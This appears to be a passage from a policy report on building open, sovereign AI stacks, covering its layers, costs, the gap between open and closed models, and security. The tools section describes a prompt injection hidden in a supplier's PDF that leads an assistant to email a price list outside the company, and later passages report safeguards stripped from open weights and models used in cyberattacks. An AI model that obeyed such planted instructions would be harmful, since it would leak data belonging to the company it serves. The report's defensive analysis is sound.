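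Either way, the swap guarantees only that the two programs can exchange messages. Quite a lot can still go wrong:

- **Tools on the provider's side disappear.** Closed providers often include web search and a safe place to run code. In *Otari*, the launch post for its gateway software, Mozilla.ai says that a company moving to an open-weight model gets a chat connection and has to rebuild the rest.
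- **The new model may use tools less reliably.** If a model makes a valid tool request 98% of the time, a task with five requests goes through about 90% of the time. At 90% per request, only 59% of tasks go through.
- The new model may accept less text, so the server rejects or cuts off a long manual that the old one could read.
- Instructions that the company wrote for the old model may work badly. For example, the new one might ignore the rule to cite a page number, or cite pages that it never received.

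If the company replaces the embedding model, it also has to embed its documents again, as with a personal memory. A small firm can manage this. An archive of 16 million tokens is twenty times the size of the personal history in the earlier example, so a laptop would take about an hour to embed it.

A useful contract therefore needs a test that sends sample requests to a component and checks the form of the replies. This test can be the same for everyone. The manufacturer also needs its own set of questions with known answers, to check whether the system still gets them right, because only the manufacturer knows what its staff will ask.

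### The layers, from hardware to updates

The partners have not published a design at this level of detail, so the table and the advice below it reflect general practice.

| Layer | Main choice | Existing open components |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owned or rented, and for how many simultaneous users | Linux as the operating system (the chips are proprietary) |
| Model server | Simple, or built for many users at once | llamafile, llama.cpp, vLLM |
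| Model | Size, licence and languages | Qwen, some Mistral models, Apertus |
| Routing | Whether any request may go to an outside provider | any-llm, Otari, LiteLLM |
| Document retrieval | Search by meaning, by keyword or both | PostgreSQL with pgvector, OpenSearch |
| Tools | Read-only, or able to change things | Model Context Protocol, mcpd |
| Permissions | Where to check who may see which document | Keycloak, OpenFGA |
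| Logging | The full text, or only the facts about each request | OpenTelemetry, Prometheus |
| Evaluation | Which questions to ask, and who marks the answers | Inspect, promptfoo |
| Updates | Who installs them, and how quickly | Ansible, Git |

**Hardware.** People usually buy enough memory for the model but not for the conversations it has to handle at the same time. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes. The server also keeps intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. For a model with 48 layers, each storing 8 pairs of lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, that comes to 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes can hold the model and five such conversations, so a sixth employee has to wait. Ten simultaneous conversations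 would need about 31 gigabytes, including the model.

The **model server** loads the weights and answers requests. Simple servers suit a single user, while vLLM and similar programs process many people's requests together, which uses the hardware far more efficiently. Each model learned to read conversations with particular markers between the turns, and a common fault is that the server inserts a different model's markers. This is hard to spot because the server keeps running but gives worse answers, which staff blame on the model.

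Companies often choose the **model** from a public ranking and discover later that it handles their staff's French badly, or that its licence restricts commercial use. The ability to read very long inputs deserves a separate check. Mozilla reports that in a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% and the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. A company with an open model should generally give it a few relevant passages rather than the whole archive.

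**Routing** software receives every request and selects the model that answers it. In *Sovereign AI*, Mozilla.ai advises companies that rent a closed model to keep an open-weight or in-house one as a fallback, in case the provider cuts them off. Using an outside provider as the fallback for an in-house model is dangerous, because the router can automatically send confidential documents outside the company without the employee noticing. The safest default for a private system is to return an error when the in-house server is busy.

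For **document retrieval**, embedding search works well when wording differs but badly for codes. It may treat "M12 8.8" and "M12 10.9" as nearly the same, although they are bolts of different strength. Keyword search distinguishes them, so most systems should use both. Search can also return old revisions of a manual, because they match a question just as well as the current one.

**Tools** let the model do more than write. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program publishes a list of its tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs, and any compatible assistant can call them. Tools that act become dangerous when the assistant also reads text from outside the organisation. A supplier's PDF could contain a hidden instruction to email the price list to an outside address, and an assistant with an email tool might follow it. Asking the employee to approve each action gives only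 limited protection, since Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. It is safer to start with tools that can only read.

The typical mistake with **permissions** is to give the assistant a single account that can open every file. This is the quickest way to get a demonstration working, but it lets any employee read any file by asking the assistant. Permissions copied into the search index also go out of date. If the index updates overnight, an employee who leaves the finance team in the morning can still search the team's files until the next day.

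**Logging** can expose documents to people who lack permission to read them. A log of full requests includes the passages the system retrieved, so whoever maintains the server can read extracts from the personnel files. Recording the user, time, model version and passage identifiers is usually enough to investigate a wrong answer.

**Evaluation** tends to lapse. Perrone, who writes the newsletter *The AI Engineer*, describes a typical test set as a document that someone keeps forgetting to update. The set also needs to be large enough to detect small changes in accuracy. If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could easily be from 84% to 96%, so a drop of three points after a model change is weak evidence that the system got worse. Comparing individual answers before and after the change is more informative than comparing the totals.

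A company that stops renting its AI system becomes responsible for **updates**. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline of recent flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Security researchers working with AI models reported the flaws on 24 August 2026. The repaired versions appeared on 21 October, and code for exploiting the flaws was spreading the same day. A firm that installs updates once a month could have run vulnerable software for weeks. The Linux Foundation (2025) found that 71% of organisations expect a support provider to respond within 12 hours for open source software in production, and 53% expect guarantees of long-term support. Somebody will have to make such promises for the reference implementation before a hospital can depend on it.

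### From an employee's question to a cited answer

Suppose the small manufacturer in the partners' example has 5,000 documents, which the software has split into 40,000 passages of 400 tokens. A machine operator asks, "How tight should the clamp bolts on press 4 be?"

Three documents are relevant to the question. The manual gives a torque of 85 newton-metres, and a service bulletin from March 2025 raises it to 95. The third, an incident report that only management may read, is the closest match. It describes a bolt that came loose and injured a worker, names the worker, and discusses whether to discipline a supervisor.

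The operator has signed in with her company account, so the application gets her groups, "all staff" and "production", from the sign-in system. It doesn't rely on what she types, because she could claim to be the managing director.

The software then searches by meaning and by keyword, but only among passages that one of her groups may read. Each passage carries a list of permitted groups, copied from the folder its document came from. The incident report's list contains only "management", so the search skips that report. The search returns 20 passages. A second model, called a reranker, compares each of them with the question more closely and keeps the best five, including the manual page and the bulletin.

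The application numbers the five passages and adds their titles, dates and page numbers. It sends them to the model on the company's server, along with the question and an instruction to cite a passage for every claim. The whole prompt comes to a little over 2,000 tokens. The model answers that the bolts need 95 newton-metres according to the bulletin, which replaced the manual's figure of 85.

Before showing the answer, the application checks that each citation number matches a passage it supplied, and that the figure "95" appears in the bulletin passage. These checks catch invented references and miscopied figures. They can't detect whether the model has misunderstood the passage, so the operator also gets a link to the page. When she clicks it, the document system checks her permission again. The log records which passages she received and which version of the model answered.

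The order of these steps matters because if the software searched everything first and removed the forbidden passages afterwards, the incident report could take up most of the top five places and push out the bulletin. Giving the model the report and telling it not to reveal the contents would be worse. Goel and colleagues' language-model filter for personal memories, described earlier, still left private details in nearly a third of messages. Comparing two lists of group names, by contrast, gives the same result every time.

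Restricted information can still reach the operator in other ways. Many systems save answers to common questions to reduce the load on the server. If a manager asked about press 4 an hour earlier, the operator could receive the manager's answer, including details of the injury, unless the system saves answers separately for each set of permissions. Training the model further on all the company's files is riskier, because everyone uses the same weights and filtering documents can't remove what the model learned from them.

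A correct permission check can also withhold something an employee should know. The operator learns the right torque but not that somebody got hurt when the torque was wrong. The software can't fix this, so management would have to publish a safety notice that leaves out the names and the disciplinary discussion.

### What Mozilla.ai already offers

Mozilla.ai, the foundation's AI company, has open source tools for several of these layers. Besides any-llm, it offers llamafile, which packs a model and the software to run it into one file that works on an ordinary computer without installation. *llamafile Returns* announced that Mozilla.ai had taken over the tool's maintenance. The program mcpd manages a company's MCP tool servers from a single settings file, so the same set-up works on a developer's laptop and on the live system. The library any-guardrail gives developers a common way to use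 guardrail models, which check text for problems such as hidden instructions. Developers can switch models by specifying a different name.

Mozilla.ai built a broader tool, Otari, on top of any-llm. Otari is a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and its models. In *Introducing Otari*, the company says it kept seeing teams rebuild the same routing, key management and spending limits for every application. Otari gives each user their own key, so nobody handles the company's passwords for outside providers. It also tracks spending, limits the rate of requests, and supplies some of the tools that a company loses when it leaves a closed provider, including web search, reranking and an isolated place to run code. A company can run Otari itself or pay for the hosted version, Otari.ai.

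With these tools and a database, a competent developer could build much of the manufacturer's assistant. The main missing part is document permissions. Mozilla.ai lists access by role (owner, administrator or member) only under the hosted version, and those roles control who can manage an account and its budgets, but not whether a machine operator may open an incident report. Mila and Mozilla have promised access control "from the start", so document permissions will probably require the most new work from them.

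Neither partner appears to have confirmed that the foundation layer will use any of Mozilla.ai's tools. In April, Hemmadi mentioned any-llm as something Mozilla had already built, separately from its plans with Mila. The SoCal Linux Expo, a free software conference, described a talk by Krikorian in which Mozilla.ai's libraries were part of Mozilla's 2026 plan for an open AI stack, so the foundation layer will probably use them. If the partners choose Otari, they will be recommending a product whose hosted version earns money for a Mozilla company, which gives them an extra reason to make sure users can replace it.

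### Whether the project needs a new standard

Much of what the partners propose to standardise already has a standard. The Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium that the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, started with three projects and maintained ten by October 2026, including MCP for tools and Open Responses for requests to models. According to Deutscher, the October additions also included Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions, examples and scripts for agents, and two projects for the isolated environments in which developers train and run agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba donated them. OpenTelemetry provides a similar standard for logs.

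MPAI, another standards body, has already published a general framework in which a controller runs AI modules through defined interfaces, with a secure version for sensitive uses. Mila and Mozilla have far less influence over developers than the companies behind MCP, so a rival format from them could easily become just another one for developers to support.

A company needs parts that work together, and separate standards don't provide that. Perrone writes that open source tools have solved most of the problems of building agents, but each "in a dozen incompatible ways". A manufacturer that adopts MCP still has to choose a model server, a database and a permission system, find compatible versions, and retest them after each update. Mozilla and Mila could do this work once for everyone.

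The web offers a precedent. Many early websites ran on LAMP, a combination of the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP language. Each part came from a different group, and the combination became popular because it was free, familiar and known to work. Turing Post reports that Krikorian thinks a "LAMP stack for AI" is missing, and that he considers the software that connects the parts a harder problem than models or data. O'Reilly argues in *Why Open Source Matters for AI* that Unix attracted outside contributors because it had a small core and standard interfaces, even though its licence was proprietary. OpenOffice had an open licence, but it was one large block of software and never built much of a community.

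This reply justifies the reference implementation better than it justifies new contracts. Where a widely used standard exists, the partners should adopt it and state which version they tested. They would then need to write contracts only for connections that existing standards don't cover. Document permissions are the clearest example. MCP can establish that an assistant may use a tool server on someone's behalf, but each server has its own rules for which documents that person may see. A contract could require every search component to accept the employee's identity, apply the permissions before it searches, and return the source and date of each passage. The manufacturer could then replace its search engine without rechecking whether the operator can read the incident report.

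## Choosing between an open model run in-house and a closed model

In the September announcement, Mozilla says owning AI will lower costs. It expects companies to run open source AI for "the vast majority of everyday business tasks" instead of paying a provider for every request. The announcement gives no cost figures. The claim could be true for an organisation that uses its server heavily but wrong by a factor of ten for one that rarely does, because the owner pays for the server whether or not anyone uses it.

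### The break-even point

Owning becomes cheaper than renting above a certain number of tokens a month:

monthly tokens = fixed monthly cost of running the model ÷ the closed model's price per token

Suppose a server costs CA$60,000 and lasts 36 months, or CA$1,667 a month. It draws two kilowatts day and night, which costs CA$146 a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An engineer earning CA$120,000 a year spends a tenth of their time on it, about half a day a week, which adds CA$1,000 a month. The total is about CA$2,813 a month. The company breaks even at 563 million tokens a month if the closed model costs CA$5 per million tokens, or at 188 million if it costs CA$15.

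The small manufacturer in the partners' example would use much less than that. The operator's question about press 4 and its answer used about 2,500 tokens. If 50 employees each ask 20 such questions a day, the company uses 55 million tokens in a month of 22 working days. A closed model would cost CA$275 a month at the lower price and CA$825 at the higher one. At that volume, the company's own server would cost CA$51 per million tokens. For the server to match the lower price of CA$5 per million, each employee would have to ask about 205 questions a day.

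Many small firms pay for closed models by subscription instead. At an illustrative CA$40 per employee per month, the server would break even at about 70 employees, if it could serve them all.

The partners' example also includes a software team, which could change the result. A coding agent rereads its instructions, the files and its earlier steps each time it acts, so one long job can use more tokens than all the firm's questions in a month.

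Staff time is the least certain of the three costs. If the server takes up half an engineer's time instead of a tenth, the monthly cost rises to CA$6,813, and the break-even point at a price of CA$5 per million tokens rises to 1,363 million tokens a month. The formula should include only the extra work of running the model, since a company that rents a closed model still has to maintain its document index and permissions. The foundation layer could save the most money by reducing this extra work. Cutting it from half an engineer's time to a tenth would save CA$4,000 a month, more than twice what the server costs.

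### What real bills do to the estimate

The prices of CA$5 and CA$15 are round numbers, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published some actual costs in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on simulated cyberattacks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A full attempt cost about US$85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated US$46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and US$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

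At CA$1.40 to the US dollar, the Claude models therefore cost about CA$1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the lower price in the example. This is probably because most of what an agent reads is text it has already sent, which providers bill at a steep discount. Short questions about different documents would benefit much less. The software team's heavy use is therefore a weaker reason to run a server than it would be if all its tokens were billed at full price. At CA$1.20, the company would need to use about 2.4 billion tokens a month for a server to break even, equivalent to 24 attempts of the size AISI ran.

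The server would also have to be fast enough. Handling 2.4 billion tokens a month means about 900 tokens a second around the clock, or about 3,700 a second if the team works only in office hours. Before buying, a company should ask for speed measurements on its own kind of work, because a server too slow to reach the break-even point can never pay for itself.

Prices per token can mislead, since one model may use more tokens than another for the same job. AISI therefore also compared the cost per task, using only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost US$15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost US$6.12. In the other pairing, Opus 4.5 cost US$12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost US$0.28. These figures are good evidence that open models can be much cheaper, but they leave out the harder tasks, where a cheap model may fail and the work has to be redone. They are also based on the prices that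 the models' makers charge, so they support renting an open model more than owning a server.

### Renting an open model

Because anyone may download the weights, many companies run open models on their own machines and sell access by the token. The customer can use an open model without buying a server, and when one customer is idle, the host uses the same machines to serve others.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) reports that the best open model scores three points below the leading closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price. It also reports an open model scoring two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If the closed model costs CA$5 per million tokens, open models at these ratios would cost CA$3 and CA$1.50. The table shows how many tokens a company would have to use before its own server became cheaper than each alternative.

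| Alternative to owning a server | Price per million tokens (CA$) | Break-even with a tenth of an engineer (million tokens a month) | Break-even with half an engineer (million tokens a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, higher illustrative price | 15 | 188 | 454 |
| Closed model, lower illustrative price | 5 | 563 | 1,363 |
| Hosted open model at 60% of CA$5 | 3 | 938 | 2,271 |
| Hosted open model at 30% of CA$5 | 1.50 | 1,875 | 4,542 |
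| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 in AISI's agent runs | 1.20 | about 2,400 | about 5,700 |
| GLM-5.2 in AISI's agent runs | 0.64 | about 4,400 | about 10,600 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's agent runs | 0.017 | about 169,000 | about 409,000 |

No CA$60,000 server could process 169 billion tokens a month, which is 64,000 a second. For agents on DeepSeek's July prices, owning never pays.

On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Customers who find the new price too high can take the same weights to another host or buy a server, whereas customers facing a similar rise from a closed model's maker would have to switch models and retest.

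Over longer periods, prices have mostly fallen. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality costs about a sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier, so the price fell by roughly two thirds each year. If that continued, a server that broke even at 563 million tokens a month in its first year would need 1.7 billion a month to break even in its second and 5 billion in its third. This projection overstates the risk for most buyers, because companies tend to move to better models instead of buying the same quality more cheaply, and an owner can load better open models onto the same server as they come out.

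For a firm like the manufacturer, the partners' claim about cost is probably wrong if "owning" means buying a server, but probably right if it means using an open model on somebody else's. The partners allow for both, saying an organisation can install the reference implementation on its own machines "or the ones it chooses". But a host receives the company's documents, much as a closed provider does. The manufacturer's own server would cost about CA$2,500 a month more than the CA$5 closed model, so it should ask whether keeping its documents on the premises is worth that much. It might well be for a company with secret designs, but probably isn't for one that mostly asks about published manuals.

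### How far behind open models are

In April, Hemmadi reported that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, citing the research group Epoch AI. That estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI has since found an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

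The average difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Mozilla says it had fallen to 5 points by 1 September.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026. It uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since the first public closed model reached an open model's score. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A lag quoted just after a big release therefore looks shorter than the one a buyer faces for most of the year. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which matters to organisations that won't use a Chinese model.

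Raschka's rule resembles Epoch's stricter one, so the drop in the lag from six months in spring to three in December suggests that open models have been catching up. The evidence is weak because the indexes differ, and one figure is an average while the other is for a single day.

Government testers found similar lags for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyberattacks, AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

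### What the general figure misses

Open models lag further behind closed ones on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months. This test is closer to a machine operator's problems than most are. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is also more than half a year behind closed models on cyber tasks.

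Mozilla reports that how well Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did against closed models varied widely by task. Developers who didn't know which model had written what ranked K3 above the closed models at building website interfaces. On agent tasks in a command-line terminal, K3 scored 88.3 and the best closed model scored 88.8. But on professional knowledge work, such as reports graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from vendors' own tests.

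Mozilla estimates that closed models can also handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. At that ratio, if a closed model can do a task that would take a person twelve hours, an open one can do a task that would take about seven. The difference matters to a software team that wants to hand over a whole day's programming, but it hardly affects someone asking a question about a bolt.

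Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. And the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so the index leaves those out. Only the first reason matters to a company choosing a model, since its own questions are also private and it can't buy an unreleased model.

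*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using any single set of tests to measure the gap between open and closed models over time, because each test reflects what people wanted from models when it was written. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are impressed by recent open models, and judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its money from.

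A bigger problem for in-house use is that these figures describe the largest open models. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Holding them would take 23 of the 24-gigabyte graphics cards in the earlier hardware example, not counting the memory needed for conversations. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics card scores 23 points below, compared with a three-point gap for the best open model. If "one server" means the usual machine with eight data-centre cards, it costs several times the CA$60,000 in the example.

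A company with a modest server is more than three or four months behind the best closed models. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from up to a year earlier. Models at that level can still handle tasks such as finding a torque value in a manual.

For simple questions, accuracy affects the total cost more than the price of tokens does. At CA$5 per million tokens, a question of 2,500 tokens costs 1.25 cents. If an employee who costs CA$40 an hour loses three minutes to a wrong answer, the mistake costs CA$2. One extra wrong answer in every hundred questions adds two cents per question, which is more than the tokens cost. Before comparing prices, a company should therefore test both models on a few hundred of its own questions, without telling the markers which model wrote which answer.

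### What companies have done

Thomson Reuters is the best-known Canadian example of a company building on an open model. McLauchlan cites its internal model, trained on top of Qwen, as an example of businesses building in-house as AI costs rise, but gives no figures for the model's cost, savings or accuracy. Even if the model clearly succeeded, a small firm could learn little from it, because Thomson Reuters has its own AI researchers and an enormous archive of legal material to train on.

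Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for large organisations, has released its most powerful model, Command A+, with open weights. This gives businesses another model they can run themselves, from a supplier used to clients in regulated industries. The release doesn't yet show that anyone has saved money by running a model in-house, and Cohere's usual clients can afford engineers that a charity cannot.

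The evidence is better on what businesses choose when they pay by the token. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many different models, open models' share of tokens rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025, according to Mozilla's article in Fortune (2026). By August 2026, eight of the marketplace's ten busiest models were open, according to Mozilla.

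OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so open models probably have a smaller share elsewhere. But the figures fit the cost comparison. Businesses have adopted open models on a large scale, and much of that use runs on hosting providers' machines.

### The safety work that an operator takes over

The provider of a closed model watches for misuse, blocks some requests with separate filtering models, and can ban a user or withdraw the model. A company that runs an open model has to do this work itself and also install updates.

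Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, so the weights come with some protection, though how much varies by model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop software exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. It also found signs that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack with hidden instructions than other Chinese open models. That last result is more useful to the manufacturer, because its staff are unlikely to ask about pathogens, but its assistant will read suppliers' PDFs every day, and those could contain hidden instructions.

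A closed model doesn't remove all of this work, since the company has to limit the assistant's tools and permissions whichever model it uses.

Attackers are also using AI to find companies that have neglected such work. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warns of attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Security testers built the frameworks to probe their clients' systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen this rise since September and attributes it largely to the wide availability of the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models on a provider's servers, so withholding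 weights would not have stopped all of the attacks.

According to the NCSC, the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. But the frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

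This makes the cost estimate look too low. A tenth of an engineer's time is about four hours a week, so an alert on Friday evening could go unanswered until the following Thursday. A small firm that can't arrange regular cover would probably be safer with a host or a support company, even if its own server looked cheaper.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The release of a powerful open model also affects people who never use it. AISI describes the risk as permanent because anyone can copy the weights and run them on a private machine, where nobody can monitor them. A user with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused their cyber tasks but complied when they asked again a few times.

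AISI's hardest tests show how much a model would help an attacker. In one, an agent has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

Mozilla's Firefox is open source, so its developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Someone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly US$1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Anyone who runs open source software, including the future foundation layer, now has less time to install updates.

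Attackers misuse closed models too. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. It concludes that open models can't yet run whole campaigns on their own but speed up the work of experts. The provider of a closed model can at least close such a hacker's account if it discovers the misuse.

If open models match the cyber abilities of the best closed models four to seven months later, companies with access to those closed models have about that long to find and fix their weaknesses first. Small firms without a security team will struggle to use that time.

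Defenders use open models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

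This dispute hardly matters to the manufacturer's choice of model, because attackers can already download GLM-5.3 and gain nothing when one more company installs it. Responsibility lies mainly with the developers who decide what to release and the governments and institutes that encourage them.

### Mozilla's case for openness and Bengio's limit

In Fortune, Mozilla argues that openness makes AI safer because anyone can "look under the hood". AISI partly agrees, since some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights. Outsiders can test an open model as often as they like, and its maker can't change it during a test or cut off their access. But most open models come without their training data, so outside researchers can study what a model does more easily than why it does it.

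The other argument is about power. If only three or four companies have capable models, they decide what everyone else may do with AI and at what price. Surman told Hemmadi he expects AI to develop as servers did, where Linux became the standard even though Microsoft had once dominated computing. Open weights already limit prices, including for DeepSeek's customers. But they spread power less than free software did, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and those companies can stop releasing the weights of new ones.

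Mozilla answers the safety worry with a framework that Surman presented in August 2026 in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts that Mozilla held with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Communications of the ACM has published the full version. The framework treats openness as a matter of degree and assesses each component separately, including the data, code, weights and documentation. It deliberately doesn't set one correct level of openness for every system. Mozilla also argues that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the risk also depends on the safeguards, moderation and rules around it.

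Considering each part of a system separately is useful for an organisation choosing one. A hospital, for example, could require open weights and full documentation of the developer's tests, accept that the training data is secret, and then assess its own filters and permissions. The same model could be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another that gave it an email account and access to every file.

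The framework works less well for misuse. An attacker who downloads the weights also chooses the surrounding system and will leave out the safeguards. The risk then depends largely on what the model can do, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to consider the worst system someone might build around the model. The framework provides a vocabulary for discussing that decision but doesn't define when a model is too capable to release.

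Bengio thinks there is such a point. In essays and testimony in 2023 and 2024, he said that he had supported open source throughout his career and that sharing the models available then did more good than harm. But he argued that publishing the weights of a system capable of mass harm would be an irreversible mistake, and that public authorities should decide whether to release such weights, not the company that built the system. He shares Mozilla's concern about a few companies holding too much power, but prefers democratic oversight of the most powerful systems to giving everyone a copy.

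The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, takes a similar view of the evidence. It says open weights benefit research and business, especially for people with few resources, but warns that nobody can recall them and that their safeguards are easier to remove. It makes no policy recommendation. Open models have improved considerably since Bengio set out his own position, and it is unclear whether he would now place any of them past the limit.

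Mila's work with Mozilla doesn't conflict with his view, because the foundation layer is software and includes no new weights. Most of what the manufacturer wants can also be done with a model far less capable than the best one. The software team is the hard case, because a model that is good at repairing the company's code is usually also good at finding flaws in other people's code.

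## Testing whether an AI system is sovereign

The manufacturer that pays about CA$2,500 a month extra for its own server does so mostly for control. But the chips, the model and much of the software still come from other countries, and a company or government there may be able to interfere with some of them. No single test can determine whether such a system is sovereign, because people use "sovereign" for several kinds of control, and a system can have one without the others.

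### Three kinds of control

Shared Services Canada, the federal government's computing department, distinguishes three kinds of sovereignty in its *Question Period Note* (2026), prepared for its minister. Technological sovereignty means being able to make independent decisions about technology without depending too heavily on monopolies or foreign-controlled vendors. Operational sovereignty means keeping control over how digital services run, without foreign interference. Data sovereignty means that data complies with national law and stays under the country's jurisdiction and control.

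The note is about government systems, but any buyer can turn the definitions into questions for a supplier:

- **Technological:** If you stopped serving us tomorrow, what would we use instead, and how long would the change take?
- **Operational:** Who can log in to the system, change it or switch it off, and which government can give those people orders?
- **Data:** Who holds a readable copy of our data, and which courts can make them hand it over?

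Knowing that a data centre is in Canada settles none of these questions, although its location is what suppliers most like to be asked about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* mentions a data centre in Alberta in which Meta has committed to invest CA$13 billion. Meta, a California company, will decide what runs there.

Each kind of control is a matter of degree. Shared Services Canada ranks its hosting options from government-owned data centres, which it labels "maximum sovereignty", to public cloud services, which give less control but are easier to expand. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar trade-off for Canada as a whole. Computing power that Canada owns is harder for a foreign government or company to restrict, but there will be less of it and it will probably cost more. A buyer should therefore decide how much control each system needs. A town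 can accept little control over an assistant that answers questions about bus timetables, but a hospital needs much more over one that handles patient records.

### What the federal government counts as sovereign

The government had to be more exact in November 2026, when it began paying companies extra to use sovereign providers. Its AI Compute Access Fund subsidises computing power for small and medium-sized Canadian companies that develop AI products. It now covers up to 80% of eligible costs if the company buys from a sovereign provider and up to 50% if it doesn't, as Riehl (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*. To earn its customers the higher rate, a provider must meet four criteria:

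- It is incorporated in Canada.
- It has "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority".
- It operates its computing infrastructure in Canada.
- It processes and stores data in Canada.

The ownership rule is new. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that runs the fund, used a looser test in the fund's first round. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025) counted a multinational as a Canadian provider if it had a registered Canadian entity and kept the infrastructure and data in the country. Its customers got back 67% of their costs, the same as customers of a Canadian-owned firm. Customers of a foreign company's data centre in Montréal can now get back only 50%, even if the data centre itself hasn't changed.

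Under the new rates, a company pays CA$500,000 of a CA$1 million bill if it uses the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign firm, and CA$200,000 if it uses a sovereign provider. The sovereign provider can therefore charge up to two and a half times as much for the same work without costing the customer more. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, says that steering customers this way helps create the demand that supports investment in Canadian-owned infrastructure. That should work while the subsidy lasts, but a provider that still costs twice as much when the subsidy ends will probably lose those customers.

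The small manufacturer would get nothing from the fund, because it uses AI but doesn't develop it. Its bills are also too small. At the higher price in the earlier example, CA$825 a month, it would take ten years to reach the fund's minimum of CA$100,000. The fund pays only for cloud services, so it wouldn't subsidize a server on the company's own premises, which gives the company the most control. The rules suit a software company that builds a product on the foundation layer and runs it at a Canadian host.

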